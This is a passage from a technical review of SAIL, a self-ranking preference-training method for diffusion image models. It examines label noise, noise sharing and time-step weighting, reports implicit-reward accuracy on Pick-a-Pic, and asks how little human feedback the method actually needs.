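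Most pairs of extremes are not so close. If scores follow a bell curve and noise makes up half of their variance, two randomly chosen images would be in the wrong order 25% of the time, compared with about 4% for the best and worst of eight. "Wrong" here means different from the order the judge would give with unlimited draws, and people may not agree with that order. He and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing pairs in one round. Using the best and worst images gave 0.114 on ImageReward and 26.49 on HPSv2, while random pairs gave 0.106 and 26.40. The differences are in the expected direction, but the paper doesn't measure how often repeated draws would change a label.

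Sharing noise samples can reduce the variance further with little computation. SOLACE adds the same eight noise samples to every image in a group, in opposite pairs that sum to zero, so no image is scored on easier noise than another. SAIL's formula uses separate noise for each image but the same noise for the current and original models. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025), a paper on diffusion models that write text, recommends sharing noise between the two models to reduce variance in preference training without extra computation.

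Averaging the score over time steps doesn't fix every problem with it, because the steps don't contribute equally. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* found that implicit rewards are smaller at high noise, where layout matters most. A plain average, like the one SAIL's formula implies, would therefore depend mainly on fine details. Giving the high-noise steps more weight has a drawback too, because comparisons become less certain as noise increases. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) accounts for that uncertainty when training a separate reward model.

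### Does the implicit reward predict people's choices?

A judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* tested several trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation set, counting how often the user's winner had the higher implicit reward:

| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 48.3% |
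| Diffusion-KTO, released model | 50.7% |
| SFT on the winners | 50.7% |
| DSPO | 51.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO with reference updates and time-step weighting | 60.1% |

The released Diffusion-DPO model did no better than chance, although it had trained on the full dataset. SAIL's first judge comes from the same kind of training on 6% of the data. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports 54.0% for the aesthetic predictor, 64.8% for HPSv2 and 67.2% for a reward model built from Stable Diffusion 1.5, all on pairs from version 1 of Pick-a-Pic. A diffusion network can evidently learn to judge images fairly well when trained to do so.

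SAIL's judge may be more accurate than 48.3%. The paper with the accuracy test doesn't specify how many draws it used per image, and using a single draw would pull any judge's accuracy toward 50%. SAIL also replaces its reference model between rounds, and the version that reached 60.1% also had its reference model replaced during training. But the test pairs came from other generators, while SAIL ranks images from one model, and those images may differ less and be harder to rank.

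He and colleagues could have settled part of this with data they already had. About 800,000 human-labeled Pick-a-Pic pairs were left over from the starting set. Scoring 5,000 of them with 10 draws each would take about as much computation as generating 2,000 images with guidance, compared with the 400,000 images Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated over SAIL's three rounds. Repeating the test after each round would show whether accuracy rises with the judge's confidence.

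If the judge is close to chance, most of SAIL's gains must come from the extra training, the new reference models and the human pairs in the mixture.

### How minimal is the human feedback?

The claim that SAIL uses 6% of the usual data is correct for training. The starting set of 50,000 human choices would cost $2,500 at 5 cents each, but it is still 40 times the size of the 1,250 human labels in DeDPO's main experiment. The results don't show how few human choices SAIL needs, because He and colleagues don't try a smaller starting set.

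SAIL improved scores more when it started from a larger set of human-labelled pairs. Starting from a Diffusion-DPO model trained on all the pairs, two rounds of SAIL raised ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.21 to 0.43 and PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27. Two rounds from the smaller set raised ImageReward only from 0.07 to 0.17 and PickScore from 20.80 to 20.95. The prompts came from a different collection, which may explain some of the difference, but self-ranking seems to add to a large human dataset rather than replace it.

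The evaluation relies on far more human feedback than the training does, because PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all learned from large sets of human choices. *ImageReward* (2023) reports that its accuracy improved significantly as its dataset grew. SAIL never uses these scores as labels, so the evaluation doesn't contradict the claim about training. But a developer with only 50,000 human choices and no reward model couldn't use such scores to tell when another round had stopped helping. The SAIL paper includes no study in which people compare the final images.
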